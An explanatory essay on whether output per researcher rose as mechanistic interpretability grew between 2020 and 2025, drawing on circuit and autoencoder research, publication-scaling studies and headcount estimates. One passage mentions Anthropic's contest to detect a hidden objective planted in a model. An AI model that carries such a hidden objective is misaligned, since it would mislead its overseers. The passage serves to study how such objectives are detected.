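# Did output per researcher rise as mechanistic interpretability grew from 2020 to 2025?

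## What happened to mechanistic interpretability between 2020 and 2025?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by identifying its internal parts and how they work together. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by doing simple arithmetic with a very large collection of numbers, its parameters. An automatic training process adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the outputs resemble the examples in the training data, so nobody writes the resulting procedure by hand or knows beforehand what it will be. Researchers can read every parameter and every intermediate result the network computes (its activations), but they lack an account of what these numbers mean. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based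 Language Models*, compare the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

Older methods of explaining a network mostly relate its inputs to its outputs. A saliency map, for instance, marks the parts of a photograph that most affected the network's output. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that such methods leave the computation itself unexplained. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) set a practical standard in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*: people understand a network's decisions when they know its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. They judged that the field still had a long way to go. Researchers also disagree about how much earlier work on the insides of networks should count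 as "mechanistic".

The field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda, the head of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in July 2025. To judge whether each researcher also achieved more, it helps to know first what counts as an achievement in this field.

### An example: how a model completes repeated text

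A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes the tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Every head adds its result to a running record that later layers can use.

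In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) took apart transformers with only one or two layers. In the two-layer ones, they found a pair of attention heads that together complete repeated text. Rai and colleagues give the example of the name "Dursley", which the model reads as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". If the name has appeared once and the text reaches "Mr D" again, the two heads lead the model to predict "urs" next.

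1. While processing the first mention, a head in the earlier layer has written a note at the position of "urs", recording that the token just before it was "D".
2. At the second "D", a head in the later layer compares the current token with the notes at all earlier positions. The match is at "urs", and so the head draws its information from there.
3. The later head copies "urs" into the running record, which raises the model's score for "urs" as the next token.

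The later head is an induction head. The job takes two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the first "urs" and the second "D" initially share no information. Ordinary training produces this arrangement without anyone designing it. The rule also works regardless of which tokens are involved. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies induction heads by feeding a model a sequence of random tokens and then repeating it, so that memorised phrases can't help.

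Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic investigated whether the mechanism mattered outside toy models. They followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations, experiments that switch off one head and measure what the model loses. In language models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, just as the models suddenly became much better at using earlier text to predict later text (in-context learning). When the team changed the design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Switching the heads off in small models removed much of the ability. The team calls its evidence strong and causal for small models with only attention layers. For large models the evidence was mainly correlational, and they warn that something else could explain it.

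*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling every induction head reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial sequence task. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. The 2025 team could test induction heads without first having to discover and name them, which is one way a growing field could make its researchers more productive.

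### From Distill to sparse autoencoders, 2020 to 2024

The vocabulary for such findings took shape in March 2020, when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that researchers study neural networks roughly as biologists study cells. They used "feature" to mean a meaningful property of the input that the network represents internally, generally as a particular combination of neurons (the individual units in a layer). Curves, wheels and floppy ears are examples from a vision model. A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them, such as those through which a car detector draws on wheel and window detectors. Later writers also used the word for groups of components such as attention heads, so the two heads in the Dursley example are a circuit too. Olah and colleagues also claimed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, which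 they called universality. They labelled all of this speculative.

*Zoom In* opened a series in the online journal Distill, which invited short articles on a single vision model, InceptionV1. The aim was to study the model's roughly 10,000 neurons one by one. Volunteers could join through an open chat channel, and the editors asked readers to treat the articles as early, exploratory work. The series' citation entry lists nine contributors.

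The series ran until April 2021, and Distill then went on hiatus. Olah had meanwhile left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, where the work turned from images to language. In December 2021 Anthropic began publishing essays on its own website, starting with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* explains that the team wanted to publish interactive articles and would previously have sent them to Distill. The site carried informal notes, exercises and software as well as full-length papers, so from the start much of what the field produced did not look like ordinary academic output.

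One obstacle, visible since 2020, was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They note that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single connection between them represents 25 that nobody can examine separately. The likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across many neurons. Anthropic's team studied superposition in small artificial models in September 2022, but a method for separating the features in real language models took longer.

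That method was the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite another network's internal activity as a combination of a few components, called features, that are easier to read. Researchers record the activations of one layer while the model reads a large amount of text, then train the autoencoder to reproduce each recorded pattern using only a few of its own units at a time. Because the autoencoder has many more units than the layer has neurons, a unit can specialise in one thing, and a person can often tell what that is by reading the passages that switch it on. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 2023) applied the technique to a one-layer language model. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features.

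In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues' *Scaling Monosemanticity* did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was selling to customers. The paper is among the best known in the field, but Templeton and colleagues did not post it to a preprint server until May 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the team found over 30 million features, and he guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more. He also describes the demonstration that made the method famous outside the field. The team amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

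The first academic workshop devoted to mechanistic interpretability took place in July 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vienna. By then, several large AI companies had mechanistic interpretability teams, and universities, nonprofits and a few start-ups were also doing this research.

### Releases and doubts in 2025

In 2025 the leading laboratories made more of their tools freely available. Anthropic released code for tracing circuits in May, and in December Google DeepMind released a second large set of pretrained autoencoders for its open Gemma 3 models. Circuit tracing follows the chain of features that leads to a particular answer. In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which combines with the idea of a capital to produce "Austin".

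The same year, Amodei and Nanda disagreed openly about what the research was good for. Amodei thought the field was close to a breakthrough. He bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models, somewhat like a medical scan, and he worried mainly that AI might advance too fast for it. Nanda had become less optimistic. He told Wiblin that he no longer expected anyone to reverse-engineer a model fully, and that sparse autoencoders, the technique the field had bet on most, were useful but overhyped.

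Anthropic ran a contest in which teams tried to discover a hidden objective that colleagues had planted in a model, and some of the successful teams used interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders. But when Nanda's group tried to detect harmful requests, the autoencoders did worse than a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to recognise one chosen concept, which takes very little compute to run. The two results are compatible, since the contest involved finding an objective the teams had not been told, while the detection task began with a known target. They do not settle how much the whole programme is worth. In their later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still treat it as unclear whether current methods can handle the failures that ordinary behavioural testing misses.

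### The question

Did each researcher produce more as the field grew? Each new researcher would have added more to the field's output than the last if newcomers made others more productive, and less if they hindered one another.

Shared tools are the clearest reason to expect that output per researcher rose. Sawant and Krejčí describe TransformerLens, a free software library originally written by Nanda, which lets anyone record and alter a model's activations without first building the tools to do so. Autoencoders take more resources to make. Nanda's team used 20 petabytes of storage, and about as much computing power as it took to train the large language model GPT-3, to make one set for Google's Gemma 2 models. But a student can then use the set with few resources, and each additional user spreads the original investment over more research. Tutorials can also be reused by many people, and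 Nanda considers the field's teaching materials better than those of newer areas of AI safety.

Most of the evidence of crowding is anecdotal. Rai and colleagues report public complaints from researchers that many studies in the field reinvent existing techniques or overlook earlier work. Nanda said that some people were still working out how small networks solve toy arithmetic problems, which had been popular three years earlier, although he thought this no longer taught anyone much.

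Output per researcher may depend heavily on whether the universality claim of 2020, that the same circuits recur across models, is true. If it is, one person's discovery saves work for everyone who studies another model. If it isn't, Rai and colleagues observe, researchers will have to put significant separate effort into each model and each task. Adding people would then get more models examined without making anyone's work easier.

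Whether output per researcher rises as the field grows affects decisions about where to send money and people. Suppose a foundation can pay for twenty more researchers. If newcomers raise each other's output, there is a case for placing all twenty in mechanistic interpretability and paying for the shared tools and training through which they help one another. If newcomers crowd each other, the twenty may do more good in a smaller field. In 2025, Amodei and Nanda gave advice on this choice that seemed to conflict. Amodei called it an ideal time to join and wanted many more academics and independent researchers. Nanda also wanted more talented people, but he expected mechanistic interpretability to attract more than its share of them because its puzzles are so appealing, and he thought anyone without a strong preference should probably choose a more neglected part of AI safety. Neither gave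 figures on what an additional researcher produces. Falling output per person would not by itself prove Nanda right, since a crowded field can still be the best use of money if its results are valuable enough.

Growth in total output does not show whether output per researcher rose, because the total would rise in almost any case. In an invented example, ten researchers produce ten useful results a year, and some years later two hundred produce 150 a year. Total output has grown fifteenfold, but output per person has fallen from one result a year to three quarters of one. If the two hundred had produced 400, output per person would have doubled. Even that would not show that the newcomers caused the increase, since computers also became more powerful over the same years and AI systems began to write much of the code.

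## What would it mean for output per researcher to rise?

Output per researcher is the field's total output divided by the number of people who produced it. A foundation with money for twenty more researchers needs to know the marginal output instead, which is the change in total output when one more person joins. Output per researcher can rise while marginal output falls.

Marginal output includes the newcomer's effect on everyone else's output. A programmer who maintains a library that saves forty colleagues a week of work each adds a lot to the total, even without publishing anything. Someone who publishes a good result a month before another group would have done so adds very little.

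Take an invented field that grows by ten researchers at a time.

| Researchers | Results a year | Average per researcher | Added by each extra researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | – |
| 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 45 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 64 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 80 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 60 | 90 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The ten people who took the field from thirty researchers to forty added 1.9 results each, fewer than the 2.5 that each of the previous ten had added. The average still rose, because researchers had averaged only 1.5 before. Newcomers don't pull the average down until the field passes fifty researchers, and even then the total keeps growing. A funder who saw output per researcher rise between thirty and forty would therefore be wrong to conclude that the next ten people would add even more.

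Comparing growth rates gives the same answer and doesn't require knowing the level of output. When headcount grew 33%, from thirty to forty researchers, output grew 42%, which economists call increasing returns. When headcount grew 20%, from fifty to sixty, output grew only 12.5%.

### The exponent test in six fields

Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, made this kind of comparison for six growing areas of science. Their formula is

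new publications = C × (new authors)^α

where C is a constant that sets the scale and α is the scaling exponent. Dividing both sides by the number of new authors shows that publications per new author are proportional to (new authors)^(α − 1). If α is 1, publications per head stay the same as the field grows. If α is above 1 they rise, and if it is below 1 they fall. Each doubling of new authors multiplies publications per head by 2^(α − 1).

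The team searched several large publication databases by keyword and citation, removed duplicates and matched authors' names. For each year, they counted the papers on a topic and the people publishing on it for the first time, then found the α that best fitted the two series. The last column below is calculated from their exponents.

| Field | α | Papers per new author when new authors double |
|---|---|---|
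| Quantum computing, above about 1,000 new authors a year | 1.37 | up 29% |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.32 | up 25% |
| Cosmological inflation (the early universe's rapid expansion) | 1.28 | up 21% |
| Cosmic strings (hypothetical defects left over from the early universe) | 1.13 | up 9% |
| Quantum computing, below about 1,000 new authors a year | 1.00 | no change |
| H5N1 influenza (bird flu) | 0.87 | down 9% |
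| Prions and scrapie (diseases caused by misfolded proteins) | 0.78 | down 14% |

Bettencourt and colleagues read an exponent above 1 as a sign that a field is opening up, and one below 1 as typical of a subject that is running out of opportunities. Bird flu fits this reading badly, because its exponent was 0.87 even though it was among the youngest of the six fields and was growing fast with no sign of levelling off. The two technological fields had the highest exponents, which surprised the team a little, since one might have expected theoretical physics to rank first because theorists need hardly any equipment. They suggested that heavy funding and media attention might explain the result, in which case part of the exponent reflects money and not the benefits of having more colleagues.

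In quantum computing, the number of papers grew in step with the number of new authors until around 1994–95, then grew faster. The team that studied this links the change to new algorithms and experiments that gave people something definite to work on. Mechanistic interpretability may have had a similar turning point when sparse autoencoders arrived in 2023, but the six annual figures from 2020 to 2025 are too few to distinguish a change of exponent from ordinary variation.

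A single exponent can also hide a turning point. In a formula of this type, marginal output is always α times average output, so the two must rise or fall together. They don't always do so in the invented field above, where the exponent is 2 up to thirty researchers, about 1.2 between thirty and forty, exactly 1 between forty and fifty, and 0.65 after that. Someone who compared only the first and last rows would get 1.6 and conclude that returns were still increasing, although average output had already begun to fall.

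A more basic problem with applying the test to researchers' productivity is that the right-hand side of the formula counts only the people who entered the field that year, while the left-hand side counts papers by everyone in it. Suppose every researcher writes exactly one paper a year, alone, and never leaves the field. If 10, 20, 30 and 40 people enter in four successive years, the field produces 10, 30, 60 and 100 papers. Papers per entrant rise from 1 to 2.5 and the exponent comes out at about 1.7, although each researcher still writes one paper a year.

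How much this matters depends on how long people stay in a field. Bettencourt and colleagues also fitted a model borrowed from epidemiology, in which researchers pick up an idea from one another, spend time in training, publish on the topic and eventually stop. The fitted publishing period ranged from about six months for cosmic strings to ten years for carbon nanotubes. Long publishing periods can't account for all the high exponents, since quantum computing had the highest exponent and a fitted publishing period of less than a year. For mechanistic interpretability, the number of researchers active in a given year is still the safer denominator.

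### People and signatures

In *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2017) counted all the authors in a field in two ways. They compared 851 subfields of physics, 767 of mathematics and 129 of economics, using about four decades of data that ranged from some 240,000 papers in economics to more than 700,000 in mathematics. They totalled each subfield's papers and authors over the whole period, then fitted one exponent across all the subfields of a discipline.

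| Discipline | α, each person counted once | α, every appearance of an author counted |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 1.036 | 0.877 |
| Mathematics | 1.074 | 0.962 |
| Economics | 1.010 | 0.947 |

With each person counted once, larger subfields have slightly more papers per head. If someone who signs five papers counts five times, every exponent drops below 1, and the same data seem to show that larger subfields are less productive. The reason lies in a simple identity:

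papers per person = papers signed per person ÷ authors per paper

If ten researchers each write one paper a year alone, they produce ten papers. If they work in pairs the next year, and each does half the work on two papers, the group still produces ten. The number of papers per researcher has not changed, even though each person is now an author of two papers a year instead of one.

Papers divided by signatures is the inverse of the second half of the identity, the number of authors per paper. An exponent below 1 in the right-hand column therefore means that papers in larger subfields have more authors. It doesn't measure how much each person produces.

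Combining the two columns gives a rough breakdown, which Dong and colleagues did not calculate. In a mathematics subfield with twice as many people as another, each person signs about 8% more papers and each paper has about 3% more authors, which leaves about 5% more papers per person. In physics, each person signs about 13% more papers, but each paper has about 11% more authors, so the gain per person is only about 2.5%. These figures are approximate because the fitted lines do not combine exactly, especially in physics. Judging by physicists' publication lists would therefore greatly overestimate how much more each person produces in a large subfield.

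The number of papers an average mechanistic interpretability researcher is an author on is a poor measure of output if teams have grown. Fractional counting, which splits the credit for each paper among its authors, avoids this problem, as does dividing the field's papers by the number of different people who wrote them. Neither method accounts for the difference between people who wrote one interpretability paper as a side project and people who worked on nothing else.

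The gains in the left-hand column are also small enough for details of the method to matter. The economics exponent is within its margin of error of exactly 1. When Dong and colleagues left out physics papers with more than ten authors, the physics exponent rose from 1.036 to 1.091, which moved physics from below mathematics to above it. They also treated people with the same surname and initials as one person, and 9% of the matches they sampled in one physics subfield were actually different people. Large subfields have more people who share a name, so this error probably makes them look more productive than they are.

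The result was clearer for citations. People in larger subfields received noticeably more citations each, with exponents relating citations to authors of 1.087 in physics, 1.157 in mathematics and 1.148 in economics. But a larger subfield also has more people who can cite each paper, and the exponents do not distinguish that effect from better work.

### Comparing subfields and following one field

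The comparison across subfields does not show how output per researcher changes as a field grows. Suppose researchers in a subfield of 100 people have always written one paper a year each, and those in a subfield of 1,000 have always written 1.2, because their subject suits shorter papers. Fitting an exponent to these two subfields gives 1.08, almost the same as in mathematics. But if the small subfield grew tenfold, its members might still write one paper a year each.

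Totals over decades also distort output per researcher. Each person counts once but their papers accumulate, so an older subfield can have more papers per person simply because its members have had longer to write. This may be one reason Dong and colleagues got lower exponents when they used single years, a difference they could not explain.

Following one field over time avoids comparing subjects with different habits, but team size and other things can change along with the headcount. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) followed nine fields and counted the links between co-authors. In all nine, links grew faster than authors, with exponents from 1.05 for bird flu to 1.38 for cosmological inflation. In nanotechnology, at 1.36, a doubling of authors went with about 28% more co-authors per person. This is a reason to check team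 size before treating a rise in papers signed as a rise in productivity, though it does not prove that papers had more authors, since one person can write two-author papers with many different partners.

We can't tell from the two studies which of these fields mechanistic interpretability resembles, so whether its output per researcher rose has to be judged from its own data. If we borrowed an exponent instead, the answer would depend heavily on which field it came from. For a field that grew from 10 people to 320, output per person would rise by about 29% with the exponent for mathematics subfields, be 2.6 times as high with the one for cosmological inflation, and fall by more than half with the one for prions.

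### Progress towards a fixed target

These exponents all measure output in papers. Economists who study innovation often prefer to choose something that research is supposed to improve and divide its rate of improvement by the research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define research productivity as the growth rate of the chosen quantity divided by the effective number of researchers.

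The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers. The OECD describes it as the number of scientists a budget could employ if all of it went to hiring them. An interpretability team with a budget of $30 million, in a place where researchers cost $300,000 each, would count as 100 effective researchers even if it employed only 40 people and spent the rest on computing. The measure suits interpretability because one group may train large autoencoders while another studies a toy model on a laptop.

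The best-known case in Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. That pace, about 35% a year, held roughly steady from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers working on chips rose 18-fold. Each researcher was therefore responsible for one eighteenth as much of the growth, an average fall of 6.8% a year. Most of their estimates of the fall ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which companies' spending they included. They kept the 18-fold figure as their headline example when the paper appeared in the *American Economic Review*.

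Research productivity has fallen in most other cases too. For the United States economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Research productivity in maize breeding fell by nearly 10% a year between 1969 and 2009. But research productivity in cotton rose by 1.3% a year when Bloom and colleagues included research on crop protection as well as on seeds.

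Cancer research is the most relevant example for a young field. Its productivity, measured as years of life saved per publication, rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then declined. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas new ideas may get easier to find before they get harder. If mechanistic interpretability followed that path, a rise between 2020 and 2025 would be weak evidence about productivity in later years.

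In the medical cases, Bloom and colleagues had no good figures for spending by disease, so they used the number of papers to measure research effort and put that number in the denominator. If a field's researchers published twice as many papers without improving anything that patients care about, the field would do well on Bettencourt and colleagues' test and badly on this one.

The economists' result depends heavily on their assumption that a constant flow of ideas produces steady percentage growth. Under that assumption, keeping up 35% growth a year with 18 times the effort counts as an 18-fold decline in output per researcher. If output were instead the number of transistors that researchers added to a chip each year, output per effective researcher would have risen more than 100,000-fold, because 43 years of doubling multiplies the count by about three million. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*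 raises this objection, accepting that research has become harder by the economists' measure but questioning why that measure should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues concede that their definition is convenient and that they are really asking whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

The size of the fall in research productivity also does not measure how much each advance makes the next one harder. Chips had one of the steepest declines, but Bloom and colleagues attribute this to how quickly research effort grew. People kept investing heavily in chips because better ones were worth the money. For each 1% improvement in chips, research productivity fell by about 0.2%, compared with more than 3% for each 1% improvement in the productivity of the whole economy.

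Two separate things can lower productivity as a field grows. Researchers may duplicate one another's work because many of them are working at the same time, which economists call stepping on toes. Or the remaining problems may be harder because earlier researchers solved the easy ones. Duplication would ease if some researchers left, but the remaining problems would be just as hard.

A simple way to allow for duplication is to raise the number of researchers to a power below 1 before dividing. Bloom and colleagues leave this out of their main calculations, partly because there is no agreement on the right power, but they check their results with a power of three quarters. On that assumption, an 18-fold increase in effort counts as about a 9-fold one, and the measured fall in the productivity of chip research roughly halves. The exponents for papers and authors combine the two causes, so an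 α below 1 would not show whether newcomers were duplicating each other's work.

Not everyone agrees that such declines come from research. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* cites growing evidence that markets have become worse at turning new technology into productivity gains. A measure based on an end result depends on every step between the discovery and that result. For example, if interpretability's output were measured by the number of faults companies caught in their models before release, it could fall because the companies did not use the tools.

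### What the target would be in this field

For AI research in general, *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks for less direct signs of a growing burden of knowledge, meaning that researchers have to learn more before they can contribute anything new. The signs that economists use include larger teams and more references per paper. The post concludes that there is decent evidence of a growing burden in AI, but that the field's total productivity need not fall if enough extra resources go into it. This is weaker evidence than a measured target would give, because teams can also grow when collaboration becomes easier or projects need more computing.

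Machine learning has quantities that could serve as a target, such as the computing power needed to reach a given score on a given test. Mechanistic interpretability had a rough equivalent in 2020, when Distill's contributors were working through the neurons of InceptionV1. One could have divided the number of neurons explained each year by the number of people explaining them. But most of the field has since moved to language models, where features spread across many neurons, so a count of explained neurons would now show little progress even if the research were going well.

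The standard of prediction that Sharkey and colleagues set might provide a better target. An evaluator could pick one model, keep a set of inputs secret, and measure how much of the model's behaviour on them researchers can predict from its mechanisms. If this share rose by 2 percentage points a year with 20 effective researchers and later by 6 points a year with 300, annual progress would have tripled, but progress per researcher would have fallen to a fifth of its earlier level. This could happen even if papers per researcher had risen.

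Testing methods on the same model every year would miss some progress. Companies want to understand their newest systems, and a test on an old, small model would not show that a team could now explain a much larger one equally well. But if evaluators switched to the latest model each year, the test would get harder each time, and scores might fall only because models had grown faster than methods improved.

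A practical target, such as finding a hidden objective that someone has planted in a model, is closer to what safety teams need, and evaluators could build a new case every year. But simpler methods may do the task better, as probes did in the test by Nanda's group. Better results would count as progress in mechanistic interpretability only to the extent that its tools beat those methods, so evaluators would have to test the simpler methods too.

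Part of this could be done in retrospect. A group could take the best published methods of 2021, 2023 and 2025, run each on the same open model with the same computing budget, and score them on the same hidden inputs. The differences in score would measure how much the methods had improved, and dividing them by the effective number of researchers in between would give a figure comparable to the one for chips. To estimate that number, the group would need to know what laboratories spent on salaries and computing, or at least how many people did the research.

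## How many people were doing this research each year?

No yearly headcount of mechanistic interpretability researchers appears to exist. The published estimates cover either a single year or all technical AI safety research, and they are not all counts of the same thing. Even in a small group, the choice of what to count can greatly change the calculated output per researcher.

### Employees, authors and working time

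Suppose six people publish three papers between them in a year. The table shows who would appear in counts of employees, authors and full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person working full time for a year.

| Person (invented) | Employees of known organisations | Authors | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company researcher, full time, writes one paper | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Company engineer who keeps the tools running, writes none | 1 | 0 | 1 |
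| Doctoral student, half the year, writes one paper | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fellow on a three-month mentored project, writes one paper | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Professor who co-writes the student's and fellow's papers in 10% of her time | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Biologist who spends a month helping with one paper | 0 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Total | 2 | 5 | 2.9 |

The group produced 1.5 papers per employee, 0.6 per author and about one per FTE.

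Counting employees leaves out most students and academics, which inflates output per researcher if their papers stay in the total. It can also overcount researchers, since not everyone at an interpretability company does research. Counting authors gives a biologist who worked on one paper the same weight as a company researcher, and it misses engineers who aren't listed as authors. It also misses people whose work appears outside the sources searched. For example, a search of preprint servers for 2024 would have missed *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

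Working time is the best denominator, but outsiders can only guess at it, and it can differ greatly from the number of authors. Nanda told Wiblin that he takes on about eight people every six months through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. If each worked full time for three months and then published, two cohorts a year would add about sixteen authors but only about four full-time equivalents.

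Even those four FTEs may not be equivalent to four experienced researchers. MATS Research, which runs the programme, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It reports that a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers, and that three months is often too short to tell who could work without close supervision. Fellows therefore take some of their mentors' time. If short-term participants made up a growing share of the field, papers per author would fall even if output per month of work stayed the same.

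### A list of organisations

Stephen McAleese's forum post *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates full-time equivalents (FTEs) organisation by organisation. It lists 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research, or did so before closing, with the year each began and a category for its work. McAleese estimated each organisation's size by looking at its team page, LinkedIn, its publications and the people associated with them, then making what he calls an intuitive guess. His total was 629 FTEs, of which 604 were at the 67 organisations still active in 2025. In 2022 he had estimated about 300. The curves he fitted rise by 21% a year for FTEs and 24% a year for the number of organisations.

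McAleese labelled ten of these organisations "Interpretability", and together they have 122 FTEs. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from his list, using two assumptions about how the organisations grew.

| Organisation | Founded | FTEs in 2025 | FTEs in 2023 if size never changed | FTEs in 2023 if it grew steadily from one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 | 40 | 20.5 |
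| David Bau's group | 2022 | 12 | 12 | 4.7 |
| Tegmark Group | 2022 | 5 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 | – | – |
| Transluce | 2024 | 15 | – | – |
| Tilde | 2024 | 5 | – | – |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | 4 | – | – |
| Decode Research | 2024 | 2 | – | – |
| Simplex | 2024 | 2 | – | – |
| Total | | 122 | 65 | 28.5 |

More than half of the 122 are at two companies, Anthropic and Goodfire, so a poor guess about either would noticeably change the total.

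The label is a rough guide to who does interpretability. McAleese put all 40 of Anthropic's people under it, although Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of research programmes, lists thirteen safety teams at the company and only one is called Interpretability. Google DeepMind's 30 people are under "Misc technical AI safety research", even though Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team works there. Counting all 30 as interpretability researchers would raise the total to 152, which is too many because they include DeepMind's other safety researchers. The right figure for DeepMind is between zero and 30, and the list doesn't show how many of the 30 work on interpretability.

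### Filling in the earlier years

A list made in 2025 doesn't show how large each organisation was in 2021. McAleese assumed that every organisation had been its present size since the year it began. In the 2022 version of his analysis, he had assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew by the same number of people each year until it reached its current size. Under the 2022 assumption, Anthropic would gain 9.75 people a year between 2021 and 2025 and have 20.5 in 2023.

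Applying each assumption to the ten interpretability organisations gives two very different histories of the same field.

| Year | Present size throughout | Steady growth from one person |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 40 | 1 |
| 2022 | 57 | 13 |
| 2023 | 65 | 28.5 |
| 2024 | 122 | 53 |
| 2025 | 122 | 122 |

If each organisation is counted at its 2025 size from the year it began, the field almost doubles in 2024 and does not grow in 2025. Both results come from the method. Six of the ten organisations began in 2024, so the calculation adds all 57 of their 2025 staff in that year. None began in 2025, so the total cannot change that year.

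Suppose the field's output, however measured, tripled between 2023 and 2025. If sizes were constant, the number of researchers grew 1.9-fold and output per researcher rose by 60%. If growth was steady, the number grew 4.3-fold and output per researcher fell by 30%. The scaling exponent is about 1.7 in the first case and 0.76 in the second. The same figures in the list can therefore support a conclusion of increasing or decreasing returns, depending on which assumption is used.

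Two outside checks favour steady growth. In 2022 McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 15 technical safety staff, with low confidence and a range of 5 to 40. Assuming steady growth gives about 11 for that year, and assuming constant size gives 40. The second check is Dovetail Research, a small group that does theoretical work on agents and is not one of the ten. McAleese lists it as starting in 2022 and having five FTEs in 2025, which implies five in 2024 under constant size and 3.7 under steady growth. When *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) put the group at 1–10 FTEs, the person who runs it replied that he would call it two, averaged over the year, which is below both estimates.

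Assuming steady growth gives too low a count at the start. It puts one person at Anthropic in 2021, when Elhage, Nanda and several colleagues there published their analysis of small transformers. Companies often begin with a founding team and grow in bursts when they raise money, and neither assumption allows for that.

Both histories also omit 2020, including the Distill contributors who were studying InceptionV1 that year, because the oldest organisation with the label dates from 2021. Each organisation has only one category, chosen in 2025. The 2022 figure therefore excludes any group that studied interpretability that year but later moved to another subject. A group that switched to interpretability after working on something else is counted from the day it opened.

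Archived copies of the organisations' team pages would give better figures than either assumption. Someone could count the people named on each page at the end of every year, then ask a few of the organisations how many of those people worked on interpretability. This might take a few days for ten organisations, and it would still leave out the academics.

### The commenters' objections

Several readers of McAleese's post challenged his numbers. One recalled at most 30 people doing this kind of research in 2015, when McAleese's model had about 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and explained that he had assumed each organisation stayed the same size. His model has 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from 2010 onwards, for example, because the company began that year. He thought it might be more realistic to model organisations as growing from one person, except for those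 that expanded quickly and then levelled off.

Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen since 2022. His estimate of the number of technical safety researchers in 2016, for example, had gone from below 50 to above 100. The reader suspected that McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, in which case the 2025 total might also be 50–100% too low. McAleese replied that he had added organisations, which would raise many of the figures, but that he had also stopped assuming organisations grew steadily and now assumed their sizes were constant. That change raises the estimates for early years even if no more researchers are found, so the revisions are weaker evidence of an undercount than they seem.

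The figures for particular organisations give better evidence of an undercount. One reader thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group that McAleese counted as ten FTEs, estimated its technical staff at 18. The same researcher argued that McAleese had in effect counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so missed many who do similar work elsewhere. McAleese accepted this.

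When a reader asked why the figures for Anthropic and DeepMind were so small, McAleese said he had worked from their published research agendas and outputs, and had tried to include teams working full time on safety or interpretability. He added that large numbers of staff who sometimes work on safety could significantly raise the real total. Estimating staff from publications is a problem for measuring productivity, because a team that publishes little will tend to look small, which makes its output per researcher look higher than it is.

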